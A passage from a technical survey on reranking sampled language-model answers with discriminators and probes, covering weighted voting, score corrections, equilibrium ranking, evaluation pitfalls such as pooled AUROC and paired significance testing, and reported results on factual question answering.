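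Saad-Falcon and colleagues also estimate verifier weights with very few labels, using how often the verifiers agree. Their method assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. It would be a poor way to weight $p$ against a probe, because both come from the same generator and can share its mistakes.

### Votes weighted by the discriminator

Another approach is to take a majority vote in which each sample's weight depends on its $D$, and choose the answer with the largest total weight. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a question with two possible answers that the model gets right 60% of the time. A plain majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. If correct samples counted twice as much as wrong ones, fewer than 10 would be enough.

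They asked nine models to judge their own sampled solutions and weighted each vote by $\exp(c_i/T)$, where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in sample $i$. A high temperature $T$ makes the votes nearly equal, and a temperature near zero selects the most confident sample's answer. They tuned $T$ for each model. Averaged over four reasoning benchmarks, a weighted vote over 10 samples was as accurate as a plain vote over 18.6. The confidence measure was the probability of a "correct" verdict when the model was asked to judge its solution. The best-calibrated measure they tried was a different one, and it helped the vote least because it barely distinguished correct from wrong answers to the same question.

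Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best weights for a simplified model. They assume that samples are independent, that the generator gives the correct answer with probability $r$, and that it divides the rest equally among the $m - 1$ wrong answers. Sample $i$ should then count as

$$w_i = \log\frac{\Pr(D_i \mid \text{correct})}{\Pr(D_i \mid \text{wrong})} + \log\frac{r(m-1)}{1-r}.$$

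The first term is the evidence from the discriminator's score. The second is the evidence from the generator having produced the answer, which is positive whenever the correct answer is more likely than any one wrong answer. If every sample has the same weight, the method is a majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) similarly proves that a majority vote is optimal when all the votes are equally reliable, as with repeated samples from one model when nothing else is known about them.

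A weight can be negative, so a sample with a low score counts against its answer. In an ordinary vote weighted by $D$, weights are never negative, so an answer can win just by having many low-scoring samples. Kuang and colleagues' practical version uses the weight $\text{logit}\,D - \text{logit}\,b$, where $b$ is a threshold tuned on labelled questions. They tested it on competition maths with verifiers that check a solution's steps. The table gives accuracy with 32 samples, averaged over five generators.

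| Verifier | Highest single score | Majority vote | Weighted by $D$ | Weighted by logit with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-PRM800K | 52.7% | 57.1% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-PRM-Mistral | 58.3% | 57.1% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 65.3% | 59.2% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

With the weakest verifier, picking the highest-scoring answer did worse than ignoring the verifier. With the strongest, weighting the votes by $D$ did worse than picking the highest-scoring answer. The tuned weights did best with all three verifiers, though by only 0.2 points with the weakest. They also scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers subjects such as law and history, with 58.8% against 57.7% for votes weighted by $D$.

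This theory fits short factual answers badly. In maths, 20 samples that reach the same number have 20 different solutions, each with its own score. But 20 samples of "BMW" are the same string with the same score, so adding up their weights counts one judgement 20 times. The weighted vote then reduces to $p$ times a function of $D$, another version of the combined score above. The assumption about wrong answers also fails, because the errors that reranking could correct are mostly cases where the generator strongly prefers one wrong answer, such as BMW in the bus example.

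*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that a weighted vote can keep choosing badly however many samples it has, even when every score is exact. A common answer with half the top score can outvote a rare answer with the full score, and drawing more samples doesn't make the first answer any less common. When candidates are short, it's better to merge duplicates, score each distinct answer once and tune how much its frequency counts.

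### Counting the generator's probability twice

Sampling from the generator already accounts for $p$, because more probable answers turn up more often. If a program then weights each sample by $p$ and adds up the results for each answer, an answer's total is proportional to $p^2$.

In the four-answer example, 100 samples would contain the first answer about 50 times and the second about 20 times. Weighting each sample by the odds of $D$ gives the first answer a total of $50 \times 0.43 \approx 21$ and the second $20 \times 1.5 = 30$, so the second wins. Multiplying each weight by $p$ as well changes the totals to 10.7 and 6.0, so the first wins. The log score becomes $2\log p + \lambda\,\text{logit}\,D$, which has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, so the second answer overtakes the first at $\lambda = 1.46$ instead of 0.73.

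The reranker can avoid this by merging duplicates and using $p$ once for each distinct answer, or by counting the samples and leaving $p$ out. Ni and colleagues delete repeated programs, multiply each remaining program's $p$ by its $D$, and add up the products of programs that give the same result. This is the same kind of sum as adding the probabilities of different wordings. It can fail when incorrect programs often agree. The sum helped with Python but hardly helped with database queries, and the researchers suggest this is because many wrong queries return the same trivial result, such as 0 or an empty table.

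For short answers, $p$ is usually a better measure than the answer's frequency among the samples. An answer with a probability of 0.01 may appear once in 40 samples or not at all, but its exact probability can be computed in a single pass through the generator. Frequency is better when the samples come from several prompts or include reasoning, because one string's probability under one prompt doesn't cover all the ways of reaching the answer. A regression can include both measures, but they carry nearly the same information, so their separate coefficients will be unstable and only their combined effect is worth interpreting.

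With long solutions, the probability of a sample's text differs from the frequency of its answer, but it still seems to add little. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) tested models that write by gradually filling in blanks instead of from left to right. Choosing among four samples by average log-probability gave accuracies of 68.5%, 23.6% and 34.6% on three tests, while choosing at random gave 68.7%, 24.6% and 33.7%. Taubenfeld and colleagues found some benefit from weighting votes by the solution's probability per token, since 10 weighted samples matched 14.6 unweighted ones, but asking the model to judge each solution helped more.

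### Long answers and rare strings

The generator assigns low probability to long answers and to answers with unusual words, whether or not they are correct, which distorts the combined score.

The usual correction for length takes the $n$th root of $p$, which divides $\log p$ by the number of tokens, $n$. This can be too strong. For example, a two-token answer with a probability of 0.04 has a log-probability of −3.22, and a four-token answer with a probability of 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.61. Dividing by length gives −1.61 and −1.15, so the less probable answer ranks higher. Ni and colleagues found no general rule for when to divide, so they used the development set to decide for each dataset. Dividing also shrinks the range of the generator's scores, so a $\lambda$ tuned without it will be too high.

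Including $n$ as a feature in the regression is more flexible. It adds a fixed bonus per token, with the size fitted to the data. In the example, the longer answer ranks above the shorter one only if the bonus exceeds 0.69 per token.

Unusual wording needs a different correction. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct, so a good discriminator should score both highly, but a generator will rightly produce "heart attack" more often because it is the more common phrase.

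They derive a correction from an idealised speaker who is unsure which answers are correct. Let $p_V$ be the speaker's probability that an answer is correct, $p_G$ the probability of giving it when asked for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}$ the probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect one. The speaker never gives an answer that contradicts the request. Then $p_G/p_V$ is the average chance of choosing this answer when the speaker believes it correct, and $p_{G'}/(1-p_V)$ is the average chance of choosing it as a wrong answer when the speaker believes it wrong. If these two chances are equal, because both depend only on how familiar the wording is, it follows that

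$$\frac{p_V}{1-p_V} = \frac{p_G}{p_{G'}}.$$

The corrected generator score is therefore $\log p_G - \log p_{G'}$. To estimate $p_{G'}$, the researchers prompt the model for an incorrect answer. A simpler version subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question. Suppose "heart attack" has a probability of 0.30 after the question and 0.001 without it, "myocardial infarction" has 0.03 and 0.0001, and the wrong answer "stroke" has 0.10 and 0.001. "Stroke" ranks second by raw probability. Subtracting the log-probabilities is equivalent to dividing the first probability by the second, which gives 300 for both correct answers and 100 for "stroke".

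The table gives each score's AUROC in percent, calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. The researchers used Gemma-2-9B for the first two tasks and Gemma-4-31B for coding.

| Task | Raw $\log p$ | Minus log-probability without the question | Minus log-probability as an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming members of a category | 66.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Following instructions | 57.5 | 81.0 | 64.5 |
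| Coding | 65.7 | 72.9 | 71.1 |

Both corrections helped on every task without any training, but which one worked better depended on the task. Of the three tasks, naming members of a category is the closest to factual question answering, but it suits the method unusually well because each prompt has many correct answers, some much more familiar than others. The responses came from fixed sets that included wrong ones written by other models, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't show an effect on greedy answers. When a question has a single correct answer, the correction may promote obscure wrong answers, so it's safer to add $\log p_{G'}$ to the regression as a separate feature than to subtract all of it.

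### Equilibrium ranking

The methods described so far need labelled questions to set the weights. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) combines the two scores without labelled questions. It uses one language model as both generator and discriminator, and adjusts the two sets of scores until they roughly agree.

One method treats the generator and discriminator as two players in a game. A coin toss selects "correct" or "incorrect", and only the generator receives the result. The generator then picks a candidate answer, and the discriminator guesses the coin toss from that answer. Both players score a point if the guess is right, so they do best when they agree on which answers count as correct.

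Jacob and colleagues penalise the generator and the discriminator for moving away from the language model's original scores, because rewarding agreement alone doesn't ensure correct answers. If the question were where Barack Obama was born, the two could agree every time by treating "Nairobi" as correct and "Honolulu" as incorrect.

The method first computes the language model's probability for each candidate under two prompts, one ending in "Answer:" and the other in "Incorrect Answer:". It divides the first probability by the sum of both, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1 across the candidates. If "Chicago" has probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20 under the two prompts, and "Honolulu" has 0.10 and 0.02, the division gives 0.60 and 0.83, and rescaling gives 0.42 and 0.58, which puts "Honolulu" ahead. This correction for familiar strings is nearly the same as the one Rodriguez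 and colleagues later derived.

The discriminator's scores also need correcting, because a discriminator may rate almost every candidate as correct. Suppose it gives "Chicago" a 0.80 probability of being correct and "Honolulu" 0.90. The method rescales the "correct" probabilities to add up to 1 across the candidates and does the same with the "incorrect" ones. It then rescales each candidate's two values to add up to 1, which gives "Chicago" a score of 0.41 and "Honolulu" 0.61.

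The players then adjust their scores over many rounds. After round $t$, the generator's new probability of choosing candidate $y$ when the coin shows $v$ is

$$\pi_G^{(t+1)}(y \mid v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q^{(t)}(y,v) + \kappa \log \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid v)}{1/(\eta t) + \kappa}\right),$$

where $\pi_G^{(1)}$ is its starting probability and $Q^{(t)}$ is half the discriminator's average probability of $v$ for that candidate over the rounds so far. The penalty $\kappa$ keeps the player near its starting point, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The discriminator updates its scores in the same way, using the generator's average. Jacob and colleagues set $\kappa$ and $\eta$ to 0.1 and ran 5,000 rounds. The rounds need no further calls to the language model and take about 0.2 seconds per question in total.

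By the end, $1/(\eta t)$ is almost zero, and the formula is close to

$$\log \pi_G(y \mid \text{correct}) \approx \log \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid \text{correct}) + 5\,\bar{\pi}_D(\text{correct} \mid y) + \text{constant},$$

with $\bar{\pi}_D$ as the discriminator's average. So equilibrium ranking is also a weighted sum, with a preset weight of 5 on a discriminator score that itself changes during the game. With the starting scores of 0.61 and 0.41, "Honolulu" would gain a factor of about 2.7 over "Chicago". Finally, the program returns the candidate with the highest score from either player.

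The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-13B, a Meta model from 2023, on four multiple-choice tests. The equilibrium column uses the discriminator's final scores.

| Test | Generator | Discriminator | Product | Generator corrected with the "incorrect" prompt | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 51.9% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
| RACE High (reading) | 47.9% | 55.1% | 48.4% | 58.9% | 62.8% |
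| MMLU (exam questions) | 41.7% | 41.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 45.1% |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 60.2% | 69.2% | 59.7% | 57.9% | 61.1% |

Multiplying the generator's probability by the discriminator's score helped very little. Across six tests and two model sizes, the product scored within 0.6 points of the generator alone in 10 of 12 cases. Equilibrium ranking did much better on the first three tests, but on ARC and RACE the correction to the generator accounts for about three quarters of the gain. Jacob and colleagues didn't compare the game with a tuned weighted sum of the corrected scores, so their results don't show how much the game itself contributes.

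On HHH, equilibrium ranking scored 8 points lower than the discriminator alone. Using different penalties for the two players raised its score to 70.6%, so the method still needs some tuning. The players can also agree on a wrong answer, because both sets of scores come from the same model and can share its errors.

The advantage of equilibrium ranking nearly disappeared in the tests with sampled candidates, which are closer to ordinary reranking. With 10 samples per question on TruthfulQA, LLaMA-13B scored 33.1% with greedy decoding, 39.1% with the discriminator alone and 39.8% with the better version of equilibrium ranking. The last two scores are within one standard deviation of each other, and the researchers graded the answers by word overlap, which is unreliable on this benchmark. On GSM8K with 20 samples, equilibrium ranking reached 23.0% and a majority vote 22.5%. The method is worth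 trying when there are no labels. With a few hundred labelled questions, it's simpler to correct the generator's score for familiar strings and tune $\lambda$.

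## Measuring whether the discriminator improved the answers

A reranker can beat the greedy answer even if its discriminator contributes nothing, because sampling many answers and returning the most common one helps a little. A fair test therefore compares the discriminator with methods that choose from the same candidates using less computation, and with other methods that use as much computation as the reranker.

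### What to compare it with

Gekhman and colleagues ran most of the necessary comparisons on their pools of 1,000 samples. The table gives accuracy averaged over their three models.

| Choice | Accuracy | What a gain over it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 13.3% | The scores contain no information about which answer is right |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% | Users would do as well without reranking |
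| Majority vote | 22.0% | Counting the samples would do as well |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% | The generator's own ranking would do as well |
| Probe's choice | 23.7% | |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 44.3% | Nothing can beat it, so it shows how much room is left |

The best measure of what the probe adds is its 1.4-point gain over the most probable sample, because choosing by generator probability needs no labels or training. A random sample is a weak baseline because sampling at temperature 1 often produces improbable answers, so a gain over it alone is little evidence that the probe is useful.

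None of these comparisons accounts for computation. In the earlier example, 40 short answers took 300 tokens and a single answer took 105. If the discriminator is a probe that adds almost no computation, fair baselines are a generator about three times as large that answers once, or the same generator with about 195 tokens of reasoning before its answer. A discriminator that reads text adds more computation, so its baselines should get a larger budget.

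*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, by Jan Kirin, compares two ways of using a probe to choose answers to 180 logic questions. In the first, the probe discarded four of six partial answers after 80 tokens and then chose between the remaining two, which gave the right answer on 45.6% of questions. In the second, only three answers were finished and the same probe chose among them, which gave the right answer on 40.6%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 12.2 percentage points, and the first method also used slightly more tokens, 868 per question against 814.

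The same result can look small or large depending on how researchers report it. With 10 samples each, the weighted vote of Taubenfeld and colleagues was only 1.1% more accurate than a plain vote, in relative terms. But a plain vote needed 18.6 samples to match that accuracy, so the weighted vote used 46% fewer samples. Accuracy rises slowly with the number of samples, so a plain vote needs many more samples to achieve even a small gain.

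### Accuracy at each pool size

Testing pools of 5, 10 and 20 answers doesn't require new samples for each size. Askell and colleagues draw $N$ samples for a question, rank them by score and estimate the accuracy of reranking $k$ of them as

$$\text{accuracy at } k = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{acc}(i)\,\frac{\binom{N-i}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

where $\text{acc}(i)$ is 1 if the sample at rank $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The sample at rank $i$ wins in a group of $k$ only if the other $k-1$ all come from the $N-i$ samples ranked below it. The fraction is therefore the share of possible groups in which that sample is the discriminator's choice.

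Suppose four samples, ranked from highest score to lowest, are wrong, correct, correct and wrong. They form six possible pairs. The first sample has the higher score in three of them, the second in two and the third in one. The second and third are correct, so accuracy at $k = 2$ is $(2+1)/6 = 0.5$. The table adds the other pool sizes, with coverage from the formula given earlier.

| $k$ | Accuracy after reranking | Coverage |
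|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy falls here because a larger pool is more likely to include the wrong answer that the discriminator scores highest. At $k = 1$ the formula gives the accuracy of a random sample, which is one of the baselines. The result for a benchmark is the average over its questions.

If a correct and a wrong answer have the same score, each possible order should count equally. The formula also assumes that an answer's score doesn't depend on the rest of the pool, so it doesn't apply to voting or to selectors that compare candidates. For those methods, one can draw many random groups of answers and average the results. Taubenfeld and colleagues drew 500 groups per question from 30 samples.

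### Why a high AUROC can mislead

Researchers often report a discriminator's AUROC over all question-answer pairs, but a high value does not prove that reranking will work. AUROC measures how often the discriminator scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, and most of these comparisons are between answers to different questions. The discriminator can do well on them by recognising which questions are hard, but this does not help it choose among answers to the same question.

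*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) gives an example with ten answers to each of two questions. On the first question, nine answers are correct, and the discriminator gives all ten a score of 1. On the second, only one is correct, and the discriminator gives all ten a score of 0. Of the 100 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer scores higher in 81 and ties in 18. Counting a tie as half, the AUROC is 0.90. But the answers to each question all have the same score, so reranking picks one at random. It is right 90% of the time on the first question and 10% on the second, the same as without a discriminator.

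If every wrong answer in the example scored 0.01 higher, the AUROC would still be 0.81, but the highest-scoring answer to each question would then be wrong.

Pooled AUROC is nevertheless the standard measure. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its main measure for comparing 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. Pooled AUROC suits flagging unreliable answers, where knowing that a question is hard is useful.

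A detector can predict errors from the question alone in many ways. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) point out in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that a model may be strong in science and weak in history, and that a guess between two options is right half the time. A detector that learns such patterns in a dataset gets a good AUROC on it without any information about the particular answer.

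*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) measured AUROC both ways for three detectors that use the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including the paper's own detector, LOTUS.

| Detector | TruthfulQA, all pairs | TruthfulQA, same question | TyDiQA, all pairs | TyDiQA, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 77.5% | 67.8% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
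| ACT-ViT | 85.4% | 78.5% | 82.8% | 81.9% |
| LOTUS | 87.8% | 82.1% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score can have a high pooled AUROC, but it gets exactly 50% when only answers to the same question are compared. HARP scores almost 10 points lower on TruthfulQA under this within-question comparison than it does on pooled answers. On TyDiQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, the two scores are close. Automatic measures of text similarity supplied the labels, so the TruthfulQA figures deserve some caution.

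Leakage from putting answers to the same question in both the training and test sets raised HARP's pooled AUROC on Natural Questions from 67.7% to 81.0%.

Scores based on the generator's own certainty seem especially prone to this problem. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of how concentrated the next-token probabilities are, using five models on maths and science questions. Every measure was better at separating easy questions from hard ones than at separating correct answers from wrong ones to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the measures were close to chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Certainty can still help decide how many answers to sample. When the researchers used it for that and to weight the votes, they got slightly higher accuracy than a plain vote over 256 answers, with 82% fewer tokens.

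### Ranking answers to the same question

Gekhman and colleagues define a measure, $K$, that leaves out comparisons between questions. For a question with a set $C$ of correct answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones,

$$K = \frac{1}{|C|\,|W|} \sum_{a \in C} \sum_{b \in W} \mathbf{1}[s(a) > s(b)],$$

where $s$ is the score and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $K$ is thus the share of correct-wrong pairs that the score puts in the right order, and the researchers average it over questions.

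The bus question has two correct answers, Volvo and Volvo Buses, and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The generator's probability ranks the correct answer higher in three of these pairs, so $K$ is 0.375. Asking the model whether each answer is true gets five pairs right ($K$ = 0.625), and the probe gets all eight right ($K$ = 1).

Papers that measure ranking within questions differ in details that can change the result.

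- **Ties.** $K$ gives no credit for a tie, so a discriminator that gives every answer the same score gets 0. Zhou and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues give half credit, so it gets 0.5.
- **Weighting.** Sharma and colleagues pool the pairs from all questions. With ten samples, a question with five correct answers then contributes 25 pairs and a question with one correct answer only nine, although both matter equally to a reranker. Averaging over questions avoids this.
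- **Added answers.** Gekhman and colleagues add the reference answer when the generator never produced it. That suits their study of what a model knows, but a test of reranking should leave it out.

$K$ doesn't determine whether the top answer is right. If the only correct answer among ten is ranked second, $K$ is 0.89 but the top answer is wrong. If there are two correct answers, one ranked first and the other last, $K$ is only 0.5 but the top answer is right. Accuracy should therefore still be the final test. $K$ is most useful during development, for example for choosing a probe's layer, because it uses every candidate and so is less noisy than accuracy on a few hundred questions.

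Taubenfeld and colleagues have some evidence that how well a score ranks answers to the same question predicts how useful the score is. The table compares their four ways of measuring a model's confidence in its solutions. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Confidence measure | Calibration error | Same-question pairs ranked correctly | Samples saved |
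|---|---|---|---|
| Model states 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model states 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Solution's probability per token | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of a "correct" verdict | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The last two columns have the same order, but the calibration errors are ordered differently. Four measures are too few to prove a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect.

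### Testing a selector that sees only surface features

A discriminator that ranks answers to the same question well may still be relying on something trivial. Kirin's generator was Ouro-RLTT, a "looped" model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. A probe on its hidden states chose the correct answer on 34 of 39 logic questions, but a selector that used only surface features did so on 35.

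The makeup of the candidate pools explains this result. In 34 of the 39 pools, at least one candidate had no final answer that a program could read, usually because the model had run out of tokens. In 26 pools, every candidate with a readable final answer was correct, so avoiding the unreadable ones guaranteed a correct choice.

Kirin then built a control pool by resampling until every question had four readable answers, without checking whether they were correct. This left 32 test questions with both correct and wrong answers. The probe picked a correct answer on 27 of them and the surface-feature selector on 24, while random choice would average 20.7. The probe beat chance ($p = 0.0086$), but its lead over the surface-feature selector was only three questions, with a 95% interval from −6 to 25 percentage points, so it is unclear whether the hidden states added anything.

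For short factual answers, a simple selector could use surface features such as the number of tokens, whether the answer is a refusal, and whether it repeats a word from the question. In the bus example, "Volvo" repeats a word from the question, so repetition alone would have picked the right answer. The selector should be trained on the same labelled answers as the discriminator.

*PARALLAX* (2026) applies a similar check to any hallucination probe with an AUROC above 0.85. If the probe's AUROC is within 0.05 of that of a baseline that uses only a numerical representation of the text, the result may be an artefact of the dataset. It also shuffles the test labels and checks that AUROC drops to about 0.5, but this shows almost nothing, because random labels give about 0.5 whatever the scores are.

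Training a new probe on shuffled labels can give a safer baseline than chance. When Kirin did this in a separate ranking task, the probes still picked a best answer 33–42% of the time, although chance was 28%. Kirin hasn't found the reason.

### Errors in grading

It is hard to show that a grader misses few correct answers. Gekhman and colleagues checked 540 answers that their language-model judge had rejected and found none that were correct. But that result is consistent with up to about 0.55% of the rejected answers being correct. The judge rejected 311,324 answers to the questions about marriage, so at that rate it would have missed about 1,700 correct ones, compared with about 3,400 that it and exact match found. The researchers expect that the judge missed a few.

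Some errors come from the test itself. Seo and colleagues mention a dataset that lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so any other correct answer counts as wrong. Kirin tested 600 GSM8K problems with a limit of 224 tokens, and only 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct, so many of the answers previously counted as wrong were correct solutions that the limit had cut short.

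Grading errors do the most damage when they favour one method. If the judge that grades the test answers also labelled the training answers, the discriminator may have learned to choose wrong answers that the judge marks correct. The final comparison therefore needs a different judge or human graders. People need to grade only the questions on which the two methods return different answers, because the other questions can't affect the difference between the methods' scores. If the methods differ on 100 of 400 test questions, people need to grade 200 answers, without knowing which method chose which.

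### Whether the difference could be chance

Suppose the greedy answer is right on 144 of 400 test questions (36%) and reranking is right on 156 (39%). If we treat these as two separate experiments, the three-point difference has a standard error of 3.4 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

But both methods answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the standard error of those differences:

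$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar{d})^2},$$

where $d_i$ is 1 if reranking corrected the answer to question $i$, −1 if it spoiled it and 0 if nothing changed. If reranking corrected 20 answers and spoiled 8, the standard error is 1.3 points and the 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Pairing helps because both methods tend to succeed on the same easy questions and fail on the same hard ones.

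McNemar's test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, is an exact alternative. It excludes the 372 questions on which nothing changed. If a fair coin decided each of the other 28, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur 3.6% of the time. The test needs a right-or-wrong result for each question, so unlike Miller's standard error, it doesn't work with the fractions that the reranking formula produces.

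Questions that depend on the same fact are not independent, and neither are several sampled answers to one question. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on one reading dataset with many questions per passage. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, accounts for it by resampling whole groups. It also corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters when someone tries ten discriminators and reports the best.

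Many test sets are too small to detect the gains that reranking usually brings. If reranking changes whether the answer is right on 7% of questions, detecting a true gain of 2.5 points with 80% probability takes about 870 questions. Gekhman and colleagues had about 1,700 questions for each model, which they split at random into 200 groups. They then compared the methods' accuracies on these groups with a paired t-test.

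### Checking calibration

A program that declines to answer when the highest score is low needs calibrated scores. Evaluators can check calibration by sorting the chosen answers into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its answers that are correct.

The calibration check should cover only the chosen answers. Suppose that on half the questions a discriminator scores both candidates 0.6, and exactly one of them is right. On the other half, it scores one candidate 0.6, which is right 80% of the time, and the other 0.2, which is right 20% of the time. Over all candidates the scores are perfectly calibrated, since 60% of those scored 0.6 are correct. But the program always chooses an answer scored 0.6, and 65% of its choices are correct, so the scores understate the accuracy of the chosen answers. In other cases, they can overstate it.

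With 400 chosen answers, ten equal bins hold 40 each, and the share correct in a bin has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points. With five bins, the standard error is under 6 points. The calibration check also has to use questions like those the program will face. Askell and colleagues found that all but the smallest of their preference models were very well calibrated on summaries like those in training, but this doesn't guarantee good calibration on new material.

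A program that can decline to answer should also be compared with simpler rules for declining. When Kirin kept only the highest-scoring 70% of answers, 92.6% of those were correct if the score included the probe and 88.4% if it used surface features alone. The probe therefore helped Kirin decide when to answer, though its advantage in choosing among answers remained unproven.

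## Results when the model answers from memory

When a model answers without documents or a search engine, a trained probe has usually raised accuracy by a few percentage points. Asking the model to judge its own answers has mostly made little difference. All the tests of trained probes used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the gain for larger models is unknown.

### Choosing among 1,000 answers

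Gekhman and colleagues ran the most careful test, in which a linear probe chose among 1,000 sampled answers per question. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked who wrote a work, whom a person is married to, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers chose these four relations because each usually has a single answer that is hard to guess. The table breaks down the earlier averages by model.

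| Choice | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe's choice | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice, true answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| Perfect choice (coverage) | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

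Selection accuracy was 53% overall, with 57% for Llama and Mistral and 48% for Gemma. Out of 1,000 questions, the average probe picked a correct candidate on 237 and a wrong one on 206 where a correct one was available. The other 557 questions had no correct candidate.

The probe beat the most probable sample by about two percentage points on Llama and Mistral, but by only half a point on Gemma. The Gemma gain is about nine of its 1,735 questions and could easily be chance. The researchers' significance tests compare each method with greedy decoding, not with the most probable sample.

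Gemma's gain was small even though its probe's $K$, the share of correct-wrong pairs ranked in the right order, was 57% higher than that of the best score based on the model's outputs. For Llama, the probe's $K$ was only 14% higher. This can happen because accuracy depends only on the top candidate, while $K$ counts every pair. A random Gemma sample was right 11.3% of the time, although half the pools held a correct answer. With so many wrong answers in a pool, the probe will pick a wrong one if it scores even one of them above every correct answer.

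### Answers the generator never produced

On 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 candidate answers was correct. To test whether the probe would select the right answer if it were available, the researchers added the reference answer to every pool that lacked it. Average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%, about 1.5 times the accuracy of greedy decoding.

The earlier figure of 9% covers questions where the probe ranked such an unsampled answer first. It falls to 7.2% when limited to those where the generator produced no correct answer in any wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

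The Volvo B58 question doesn't meet the stricter conditions, because the generator wrote "Volvo", which the grading also accepts. The probe scored "Volvo Buses", which the generator had not sampled, far above every other candidate. When the researchers instead asked Gemma whether each answer was true, it gave "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980.

The extra 8.3 points amount to at most 15% of the questions without a correct sample. On the other 85% or more, the probe scored a wrong answer above the true one. A real program might not get the same gain, because it can't add only the true answer. If it took every bus maker listed in Wikidata as a candidate, it would add many wrong answers, and some might score higher than the right one. The probe may also give higher scores to the wording of reference answers, because every correct answer in its training data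 matched its reference.

Sampling more answers probably wouldn't close the gap. For Mistral on the questions about authors, the last 200 of the 1,000 samples added new answers with a total probability of only 0.003.

Even a better probe might not find the correct answer every time the pool contains one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the generator may have guessed some of those answers. If so, its activations may contain no sign that they are correct, and coverage overstates what any probe could achieve.

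### Which errors a probe corrects

Orgad and colleagues used easier questions and fewer candidate answers per question. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1 and returned the one a probe rated most likely to be correct. They had trained the probe to detect errors in greedy answers to other questions.

| Model | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
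| Mistral-7B, base | 63% | 54% | 65% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 66% | 58% | 68% | 68% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 69% | 67% | 71% | 73% |

The probe's largest gain was on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where it scored 8 points above the greedy answer and 4 points above a majority vote. The vote is the fairer comparison, since even a random sample from this model did slightly better than its greedy answer. On the base version of Mistral, the probe did worse than both the greedy answer and the majority vote.

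The researchers then sorted the questions by the pattern of answers among the 30 samples. These are the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Pattern among the samples | Greedy | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 88% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, correct at least once | 11% | 0% | 53% |
| One correct and one wrong answer, about equally common | 32% | 50% | 78% |
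| More than ten different answers, at least one correct | 23% | 38% | 56% |
| Refusals in at least half of the samples | 6% | 0% | 28% |

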